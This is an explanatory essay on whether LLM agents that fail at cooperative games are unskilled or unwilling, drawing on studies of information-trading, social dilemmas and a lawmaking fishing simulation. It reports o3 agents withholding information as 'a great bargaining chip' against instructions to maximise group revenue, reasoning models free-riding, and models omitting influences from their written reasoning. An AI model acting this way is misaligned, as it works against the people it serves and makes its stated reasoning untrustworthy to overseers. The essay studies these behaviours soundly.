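Yadav and colleagues instructed every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others. Each agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, so answering a request doesn't directly affect its own revenue. An agent that follows the instructions should always answer, while a selfish agent should be indifferent. They designed the game this way so that no hidden trade-off could justify withholding information.

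One selfish reason for withholding pieces remained. An agent can trade a piece it holds for one it needs if its partners are willing, so giving the piece away may hurt it later. But a competent selfish agent would still trade quickly, because every swap helps it and does it no harm.

To estimate what a cooperative group could achieve, the researchers wrote a program that requests every missing piece, truthfully answers every request and submits each task as soon as it can. An agent that plays this way asks in one round and submits in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete about

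10 × 2 × (20/2) = 200

tasks in 20 rounds. The program averaged 204, because information spreads as agents share it and they can sometimes complete a new task without asking anyone.

Yadav and colleagues call this the perfect-play ceiling, but it is the score for agents that diligently request pieces and answer requests, and their rules allow a higher one. If every agent sent all its pieces to everyone in the first round, all ten would hold all 100 pieces. Each could then submit two tasks in each of the remaining 19 rounds, for a combined total of 380. None of the models came close to that total, perhaps because the prompt describes sending as something an agent does after a request.

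### Automating half of the exchange

The researchers compared the ordinary game with two altered versions. In one, the system requested every missing piece from its listed holders each round, so the agents only had to answer requests and submit tasks. In the other, the system truthfully answered every request, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table shows how many tasks each model's group completed, as a percentage of the ceiling.

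| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

o3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash both did badly in the ordinary game for different reasons, although an observer might have called both uncooperative. When the system answered requests automatically, o3 rose from 16.9 to 94.9 per cent of the ceiling, so it could clearly work out what it needed, ask for it and submit the result. It gained nothing when the system made the requests. Automatic answers didn't help Gemini-2.5-Flash, but automatic requests raised it from 30.5 to 86.4 per cent, which shows that it shared readily when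 asked but was poor at asking.

Yadav and colleagues diagnosed a lack of cooperation in o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, which all did well when the system did their answering and badly when it did their asking. They found cooperation largely intact in Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, and weaknesses in both skill and cooperation in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini. They report that a model's general capability, as rated on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, did not predict its output (r = 0.16), but with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

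### Low output without bad intent

Even when requests are automatic, agents still have to submit their own tasks, and the three models diagnosed as uncooperative often failed to do so. The diagnosis overlooks this because it assumes that a group with automatic requests can fall short only if its agents withhold, delay or falsify information. The table shows the percentage of requests these models answered and the percentage of completable tasks they submitted, meaning tasks for which they already held all four pieces.

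| Model | Answered, ordinary game | Answered, requests automated | Submitted, ordinary game | Submitted, requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94.6 | 76.5 | 95.4 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4 | 65.0 | 95.1 | 70.5 |
| o3 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 44.6 | 42.6 |

o3-mini does not seem unwilling to cooperate. In the ordinary game it answered 94.6 per cent of requests, more than Claude Sonnet 4 did. When the system made the requests for the agents, groups of o3-mini completed 35 tasks, down from about 103, although no longer having to ask gives an agent no new reason to withhold information. o3-mini also did not submit nearly 40 per cent of the tasks it could have completed, and so lost revenue that a selfish agent would have collected.

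Overload could explain both changes. The system requests missing pieces every round, so an agent that falls behind may face the same requests again along with new ones. For o3-mini, messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. An agent that must put all its actions for a turn in one long list could easily leave out some answers and some of its own submissions. Claude Sonnet 4 and both Gemini models coped well with automatic requests, so the load was manageable, but failing to keep track of incoming messages is still a lack of skill.

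The 94.6 per cent figure is uncertain because an appendix gives 70.5 per cent for what appear to be the same runs. Even at the lower rate, o3-mini answered most requests, and unwillingness wouldn't explain why automatic requests reduced its output.

GPT-5-mini is a less clear case. It answered fewer than half of the requests in the ordinary game, which looks like withholding. With automatic requests, it answered a larger share, but its output halved. In ten-round games, it answered every request and reached about two thirds of the ceiling. A model that was generally unwilling to share would have held back in the short game too. GPT-5-mini may have lost track as messages accumulated, or its agents may have started bargaining after early exchanges went badly.

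Automatic requests changed almost nothing for o3, so overload from extra requests can't be the main reason for its low output. Withholding doesn't fully explain it either, because o3 left more than half of its completable tasks unsubmitted in the ordinary game. Had it submitted them all, its groups would have completed about 77 tasks instead of 34. When the system answered other agents' requests for it, o3 submitted every completable task. It was therefore able to submit them, and dealing with those requests seems to have interfered with its own work.

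### What the agents wrote about their plans

The agents also had to write "private thoughts" in every round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases that suggested deliberate withholding, bargaining or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such language in 39.3 per cent of o3's thoughts, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's and 2.7 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's, but in no more than 0.3 per cent of any other model's. One o3 agent wrote that some information would be "a great bargaining chip". o3 used market terms such as "trade" and "leverage" 27 times per thousand words, compared with less than once for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Gemini-2.5-Pro's agents planned to answer requests first to build goodwill.

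Only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's thoughts contained withholding or bargaining language. The runs that produced all these thoughts averaged 27 tasks, so its groups were doing badly with almost no visible bargaining.

These private thoughts are a field in the model's answer where the prompt requires it to explain its strategy, rather than a direct record of its reasoning, and they can omit a lot. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, studied 12 open models that write out their reasoning separately before answering. Among 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer, 55.4 per cent had words related to the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer. The reverse happened in 0.5 per cent. The absence of bargaining language from o3-mini's thoughts is therefore weak evidence that it had no such plans. Its presence in o3's thoughts is more informative, since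 a model seems more likely to omit an influence from its answer than to mention one that is missing from its reasoning.

Even an explicit plan may not have caused the action that followed it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task, but that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. A model doesn't need much reasoning to decide whether to answer a request, so o3 may have written some of its talk of leverage after it had already decided.

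The phrase search is also crude. One of its patterns is the word "leverage" alone, which would match a harmless plan to leverage the public directory. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the choice of method can matter. It applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning traces to judge whether a model had acknowledged a hint that changed its answer. Word patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4 per cent of traces, word patterns backed by a panel of language models in 82.6 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.7 per cent. One model ranked first by the panel method and seventh by Claude's judgments.

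The gap between o3's 39.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4's zero is probably too large to be an artefact of the word list. A ranking based on figures like 8.1 and 2.7 per cent would be much less reliable. The thoughts also aren't independent, because each agent sees its earlier thoughts in later rounds. An agent that initially plans to bargain may keep repeating the plan.

### Is o3's bargaining a disposition?

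o3 probably did intend to bargain. It may still have wanted the group to do well, because it may have misunderstood the game. The prompt never mentions that a sender keeps its copy, and it describes sending as a way to "transfer" information, which could mean giving it up. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". If sending a piece meant losing it, even an agent that cared only about the group's revenue would have reason to keep the pieces it was about to use.

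This misunderstanding should not have lasted long, because every round the prompt lists what the agent holds, and the pieces it has sent stay on that list. The misunderstanding also wouldn't justify bargaining with a piece the agent doesn't need. But other parts of the prompt may have led o3 to think it was competing, including a board that shows each agent's revenue and a warning that agents can alter the values they send.

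o3 behaved very differently in a maze. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave two agents maps of the same maze, each with about half of the squares hidden, and required them to agree on every move. In a published opening message to a copy of itself, o3 wrote out its entire map unasked and explained its coordinates. Pairs of o3 agents scored 0.88 on average, where 1 means reaching the goal. This counts against a general tendency to withhold information. However, two agents in a maze succeed or fail together, whereas the agents in the company each have their own revenue. o3 may share freely when it benefits from its partner's success and bargain when it doesn't, which would be a weak cooperative disposition rather than a misunderstanding.

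A simple test would be to add "You keep a copy of everything you send" to the prompt. If o3 then stopped bargaining, it had probably misread the rules. Researchers could also check which pieces of information it withheld in the original runs. An agent trying to avoid losing information would mostly withhold pieces it needed, while one trying to bargain would also withhold pieces it didn't need.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

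Yadav and colleagues tested three changes to the ordinary game:

- An explicit protocol told agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others requested and submit tasks as soon as they could.
- A bonus paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task.
- Limited visibility hid the other agents' revenues.

The table shows the percentage change in completed tasks.

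| Model | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6 | +190.7 | +22.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3 | +74.5 | +48.8 |
| o3-mini | +25.3 | +19.6 | +29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0 | +46.8 | +26.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4 | +20.3 | +113.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +20.6 | +9.6 | +3.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.4 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9 | −4.7 | −15.0 |

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* recommends, in its lay summary, instructions for models that struggle to act and a small bonus for those that hold back. o3 fits this pattern, since the bonus raised its output from 34 to 100 tasks. GPT-5-mini received the same diagnosis as o3 but gained more from the instruction protocol than from the bonus, and the paper's discussion of the protocol lists it among the models limited by competence. Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose main weakness was asking, gained only 20.6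 per cent from an instruction to ask for everything it needed. Each result comes from five runs, so small differences, such as those between o3-mini's three gains, may be due to chance.

Each remedy changes several things at once, so its effect is hard to trace to a single cause. The protocol explains how to play, but it also orders agents to send what others request, which could sway a reluctant agent. The bonus gives a selfish agent a reason to share, and it also shows a confused agent that the game rewards sharing. With the bonus, o3 answered 68.6 per cent of requests, up from 60.1. It also submitted 77.4 per cent of its completable tasks, up from 44.6, although the bonus paid nothing for submitting. Some of its improvement therefore came from handling its own tasks better, perhaps because it spent less effort negotiating.

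Limited visibility is even harder to interpret because it removed public system messages and the agents' record of their earlier thoughts, as well as revenues. GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini may have done better because they were less competitive, or because a shorter prompt was easier to handle. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was within the variation between runs.

Researchers can choose a remedy more easily when they know which step fails. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, located the failing step in groups whose members shared a goal. Four GPT-4.1 agents had to agree on the best option, such as which of three destinations to choose. All four knew the same facts, which pointed to a wrong answer, and each also knew something the others didn't. In one case, one agent knew that the river level was just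 below the bridge, and another knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. They had to combine these facts to see that the bridge was unsafe.

An agent that had all the facts from the start chose correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, but groups that had to pool them managed only 23.3 per cent after discussion. Li and colleagues then tried several remedies:

| Change | Correct choices after discussion (%) |
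|---|---|
| None | 23.3 |
| Prompt the agents to be very cooperative | 24.2 |
| Tell them that they may know different things | 36.7 |
| Tell them to share all their information | 46.7 |
| Have another agent summarise the discussion each round | 10.0 |
| Make every agent disclose everything in the first round | 96.7 |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them and had nothing to gain by keeping quiet, but they didn't bring up what the others were missing. Asking them to be more cooperative made almost no difference, because reluctance wasn't the problem. An observer who knew what each agent was leaving out could still have mistaken its silence for deliberate withholding. The same failure is harder to excuse in the company's agents, since their colleagues ask them for specific pieces of information.

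A system could also choose the remedy while the agents are working. *COOP²* (2026) presents a method that separates the quality of agents' plans from the agents' opportunities to carry them out. The method predicts which requirements of a joint task the agents will fail to meet, then gives them a way to repair each particular failure.

### Choosing a test

Solo play, which Moxnes used with people managing fisheries, can also show whether a team of AI agents fails for lack of technical ability. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two coding agents, each adding a feature to the same program, with a single agent adding both. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the solo rate. The agents sometimes broke promises about how their code would fit together, or made claims about their code that their partners couldn't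 check. Both agents fail if their changes can't be merged, so this behaviour needn't be selfish, even though it looks like bad faith. Letting the agents message each other reduced merge conflicts but didn't make the pairs more successful overall.

A solo agent may also do better because it has all the information in one place. To allow for this, Davidson and colleagues gave solo agents the same two half-hidden maps that a pair would have. About a third of the 32 models did significantly worse than with a complete map, and nearly all did worse still when they worked with a copy of themselves. The second drop measures the difficulty of collaboration itself.

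In another experiment, o3 wrote the opening message and GPT-4.1-mini agents did the rest. The pair did substantially better than two GPT-4.1-mini agents without that message. The message gave them a shared system of coordinates but no new reason to help each other, so the original pairs had lacked a good way to start.

Changing the incentives while keeping everything else the same tests willingness more directly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes such an experiment, in which six models played five games under different mechanisms for supporting cooperation. The paper warns that even when a mechanism makes cooperation stable for rational players, a model may not recognise this or act on it correctly. A model that does not respond to a better incentive may therefore be confused rather than unwilling to cooperate.

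The tests in the table are most useful together. For example, researchers learn little from changing the payoffs for an agent that has failed a comprehension check, because it may not understand the new payoffs either.

| Test | Positive result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check: ask how each action affects the agent and the group | The agent answers incorrectly | Its choices may rest on a misunderstanding | Whether it would cooperate if it understood |
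| Solo play: give one agent the whole task or resource | It still fails | It lacks a skill that the task requires, even with nobody to exploit or fear | How it would treat others if it had the skill |
| Common reward: give every agent the same score | The group still fails | Conflicting interests aren't needed to explain the failure | Whether the agents would help at a cost to themselves |
| Elicited beliefs: ask what the others will do and what will follow | The agent's predictions are wrong | Poor foresight or partner modelling may have contributed | Whether it acted on the predictions it stated |
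| Supplied calculation: tell the agent the safe limit or the best joint plan | Cooperation recovers | The agent was missing that information or not using it | Whether it cares about the group, benefits itself or is following a hint |
| Replaced partner: pair the agent with a reliable cooperator | Cooperation recovers | The original partner's behaviour, or the agent's response to it, contributed | Whether the agent would exploit the new partner if it gained by doing so |
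| Changed payoff: reward helping and keep everything else the same | The agent helps more | It can help, and the reward affects its choices | Whether it had been unwilling, or had not realised that helping was useful |

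## Failures that are better explained by unwillingness

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, foresight doesn't help the players, because no later round depends on what they do now. They don't need a joint plan either, since each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. If a player understands this and defects, its choice is evidence of how much it values the other player's payoff.

Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2. A player that values each of the other's points more than half as much as one of its own should therefore cooperate, even if it is sure the other will defect. Fear of exploitation gives such a player a reason to defect only if it also minds ending up with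 fewer points than its partner.

### Reasoning and giving

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play three such games, 100 times each. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players start with 100 points and can keep them or give them to the partner, who receives 200. In their public-goods game, four players each decide whether to put 100 points into a pot, which is doubled and split equally. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. The prompts didn't name the games or tell the model to maximise its points.

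| Model | Dictator game: average points given | Prisoner's dilemma: times cooperated | Public-goods game: times contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 47.3 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 29.7 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 100 | 99 |
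| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32.1 | 96 | 93 |

The reasoning version of each model gave less than the non-reasoning version in every comparison, though for Claude the difference was small outside the dictator game. The result in the dictator game is the hardest to explain by a lack of skill, because the model doesn't have to predict a partner's choice and keeping the points obviously leaves it with more.

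Still, none of the models was purely selfish. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but it gave away about 28 points in the dictator game, even though gifts there didn't double. This would make sense for an agent that dislikes inequality and expects its partner not to cooperate, because cooperating alone would leave it with nothing and the partner with 300 points.

The paired models may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied how much GPT-4o reasoned in the public-goods game. It contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered in one step, but 33 per cent when it had to write out 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer reduced contributions by 58 per cent. In one five-step example, GPT-4o's last step included making sure that it served its own interest, which the prompt had not told it to do.

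### Free-riding with punishment available

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a 15-round public-goods game. In each round, each of seven agents received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. In one group, members could reward or punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took away 3. Contributions grew by 60 per cent before the group shared them equally, so in a group of seven, a contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. The prompts didn't specify a goal for the agents.

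Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. Both totals include a separate allowance for rewards and punishments. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding (%) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0 | 41.5 |
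| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3 | 39.8 |

o1-mini is the clearest case of unwillingness. In one round it wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which was correct for that round. Its average payoff was almost exactly what players who all free-ride would earn.

The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to cooperate is weaker. With medium reasoning it never free-rode and tended to contribute a fixed amount. With high reasoning it contributed almost as much as GPT-4o but earned far less. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so each agent should have earned about 47.5 tokens a round, but earned only 37. Punishments probably destroyed the rest. These agents were spending tokens to enforce cooperation, though they did it badly.

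The cooperative models may also have been less generous than they looked. A Llama-3.3-70B agent that contributed all 20 tokens explained its choice partly by claiming that higher project earnings would raise its own payoff. Many people who contribute in public-goods games seem to make the same mistake. If reasoning corrects this mistake, contributions will fall even if the model cares about others as much as before.

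### Moral reasons against payoffs

A points game gives a model little reason to think that defecting will hurt anyone. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same kinds of games a moral setting. In one prisoner's dilemma, two rival companies train language models, and each can violate its users' privacy. If only one does, it captures 75 per cent of new users. In other versions, the agent can misreport earnings to a business partner or sell an environmentally harmful cleaner. The prompts set no explicit goal, and the partner either always cooperated or always defected.

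All nine models behaved more cooperatively with a moral setting than without one. GPT-4o's score, which averages how often it cooperated and how much it contributed, rose from 20.1 to 68.1 per cent. The scores of two reasoning models rose much less, DeepSeek-R1's from 0.7 to 15.3 per cent and Qwen-3-235B's from 0 to 7.9 per cent.

Qwen chose the highest-payoff action in every round of the neutral version, so confusion about the payoffs can't explain its low score. Retaliation can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 defected in the prisoner's dilemma about the cleaner, since it did so consistently whatever its partner did. Rewording the prompts changed the moral scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by only 1.8 percentage points on average.

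### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. All of them defected almost every time in the one-shot versions, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, and not always out of generosity. It sometimes identified the action with the highest payoff but then picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable".

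The researchers then added mechanisms that can make cooperation the better choice for a selfish player. One is a contract, in which players agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose a contract for the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section requires a lone defector to give the cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends with 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0, so a player earns more by cooperating whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point has this effect.

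A mediator chooses on behalf of players who delegate their decision to it. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and if both delegate, each gets 2 points.

The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

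| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with the partner's record shown | 0.32 | not calculated |
| The same, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | not calculated |

These recoveries make it hard to blame the one-shot defections on incompetence. The models could understand a contract and cooperate under it. In explaining their choices, they most often cited their own payoff and almost never mentioned misunderstanding the rules. The weaker results with partners' records are more likely to involve a lack of skill, because a model has to draw conclusions about its partner from a history of choices. The models often expressed uncertainty about this, and giving them more history made their results worse.

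### When reasoning helps

Models trained to reason did better than ordinary ones at the lake, which seems to conflict with these results. But an agent at the lake benefits from its own restraint, because the fish it leaves can breed and be caught later. Working this out gives a selfish agent a reason to fish less and shows a generous agent how to help the others. In a one-shot dilemma, an agent gets nothing back for cooperating, so working out the payoffs gives it a reason to defect.

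Two results fit this account. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that consistent cooperation in repeated dilemmas depended on reasoning about the future, not just remembering more rounds. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models cooperated more when some members of their group were steadfast cooperators, while instruction-tuned models did not. A selfish agent that looks ahead has a reason to keep such partners cooperating.

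Other results don't fit the idea that models defect because reasoning shows them the gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned at length and still cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, so seeing the gain from defecting doesn't force a model to take it. DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 without reasoning at length. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that newer models defect without reasoning because developers now train them on the written reasoning of other models. In the dictator game, the gain from keeping the points was obvious from the start, yet reasoning models still gave less. o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to nothing in a game where sustained cooperation would have earned everyone more, so it may have looked only at the current round.

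Reasoning can even lead a selfish model to cooperate in a one-shot dilemma. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar their partner was to them. Suppose a model estimates that its partner will copy its choice with probability *b* and otherwise defect. With the payoffs above, its expected payoff is 2*b* points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate if *b* is above one half. This is a probabilistic version of the reasoning that led universalizing agents to conserve the lake.

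When similarity wasn't mentioned, all the models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it was, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent, and most of those six switched completely between 60 and 80 per cent. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and rarely about the group's. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level because it treated its partner's choice as independent of its own.

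Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to cooperate because a similar partner probably will too. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly mistaken about the evidence, since they cooperated even when the similarity score came from random coin tosses.

### Agents that vote down their own rescue

The experiment Rehm published in September 2026 is harder to diagnose, because the agents had a way to save most of the group and rejected it. Besides the groups that could only talk, he ran groups that could make binding laws. After each harvest, an agent could propose a law as a short computer program. The simulation tested the program, showed the agents its effects and put it to a majority vote. Laws could cap catches, move money between agents or expel a member.

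In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 28 tons a month. Five agents needed 35 tons, but four needed 28, so the group could survive by saving enough early or by expelling someone in time. Only one of 40 groups with lawmaking reached the end without anyone starving.

The agents proposed expulsions but rarely passed them. Across all three versions of the lake, 16.9 per cent of their proposals would have expelled a member named in the preview, but only 1.6 per cent of these passed, compared with 35.4 per cent of proposals to cap catches. Self-interest explains part of this low pass rate. Qwen 3.5 122B approved 85 per cent of its own bills that would expel another agent, but 3 per cent of those that would expel itself.

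In the harshest version, agents whom an expulsion bill would have spared voted for it only 18 per cent of the time. Selfish agents should have been glad to expel others, so this reluctance looks more like unwillingness to harm a partner than greed. Some of the bills may also have deserved to fail, since 91 of the 118 that named the agents to be expelled listed at least two. Expelling one would have been enough if the lake was still full, though not necessarily after months of overfishing.

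To find out whether the voters were confused, Rehm replayed votes on fixed laws and changed what the agents saw. Explaining the shortfall of fish had little effect, so they probably did not lack that information. In another replay, a law that immediately expelled a named agent won 8 per cent of votes. The same law won 55 per cent when the expulsion was delayed and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of the voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most had understood what the law did.

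Extended reasoning raised the number of groups that finished without starvation from one in 40 to 11. All 11 had reduced their membership. The agents proposed and passed expulsions more often. Reasoning may have helped them see more clearly that the group couldn't survive otherwise, or it may have made them more willing to sacrifice someone. A measure of overfishing also fell from 57.7 to 35.0 per cent, which suggests that poor planning had caused some of the earlier failures.

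When a single agent could pass laws without a vote, every expulsion bill took effect, but only six of 40 groups finished without starvation, so reluctant voters were not the only problem. However, these rulers also passed few laws. When the group started with 100 units of shared money, 11 groups succeeded, ten of them without losing anyone. Unwillingness best explains the votes on expulsion, but poor planning also contributed a good deal to the collapse of the lake.

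### Instructions, textbooks and framing

Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, so a model that defected was following its instructions. Their results show what happens when agents pursue separate goals, but they are little evidence of what a model would do if left to choose. The other experiments can't be explained this way. Li and Shirado, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and Backmann and colleagues gave no such instruction, and in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* o3 withheld information although it was told to maximise the whole group's revenue.

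A model might also recognise a famous game and give the textbook answer. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model that did well on named games solved only 34 per cent of unnamed ones with two options per player, even when the best of four attempts was counted. In these games one player's gain is the other's loss, so they don't test cooperation directly.

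*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing unwillingness. Its larger models cooperated nearly every time when the options were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square", the models played a noisy mixture of both. A smaller model usually defected, but only when it recognised the game. Familiar words can therefore make a model appear either kind or greedy.

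However, recitation doesn't explain the results with contracts. A model that only remembered that players defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have kept defecting after a contract gave cooperation the higher payoff. The newer models mostly switched to cooperating, so they were at least partly responding to the payoffs.

A stronger objection is that models' choices depend on framing. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios, 14 models chose the action that was best for the group 10.6 percentage points less often. In Rehm's harshest version, agents accepted their own expulsion 34 per cent of the time. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. If a single sentence can change behaviour this much, a refusal is evidence of how a model behaves under a particular prompt,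 not of a fixed character. The refusal can still reflect unwillingness rather than a mistake, because the added sentences changed what the agents were supposed to value and gave no new information about the lake.

### Excusing unwillingness as incompetence

Someone who mistakes an unwilling agent for an incompetent one will probably try to make it smarter. In Li and Shirado's public-goods game, having GPT-4o reason in more steps cut its contributions by about two thirds. Waiting for better models may not work either. Tewolde, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that failures such as free-riding and exploitation "are not merely a consequence of insufficient reasoning".

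Mistaking unwillingness for lack of skill can also harm the agent's partners. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and one excuses every defection as an accident and keeps cooperating. If the other always defects, the forgiving player gets 0 points each round, when it could have had 1 by defecting as well. The defector gets 3 points each round and has no reason to change.

Cooperative agents can also become less cooperative when grouped with free-riders. When Li and Shirado put two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents in a group for ten rounds, o1 earned more by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. The group's cooperation rate fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50 because GPT-4o's cooperation decreased by more than o1's increased. In the selection simulation without any mechanism, GPT-4o disappeared because it was the only model that others could regularly exploit.

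Contracts deal with unwillingness by removing the gain from defecting, but agents need some skill to use them. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B solved the stag hunt with the other mechanisms but not with a contract. Greed can't explain a failure in that game, so the contract may have been too complicated for them.
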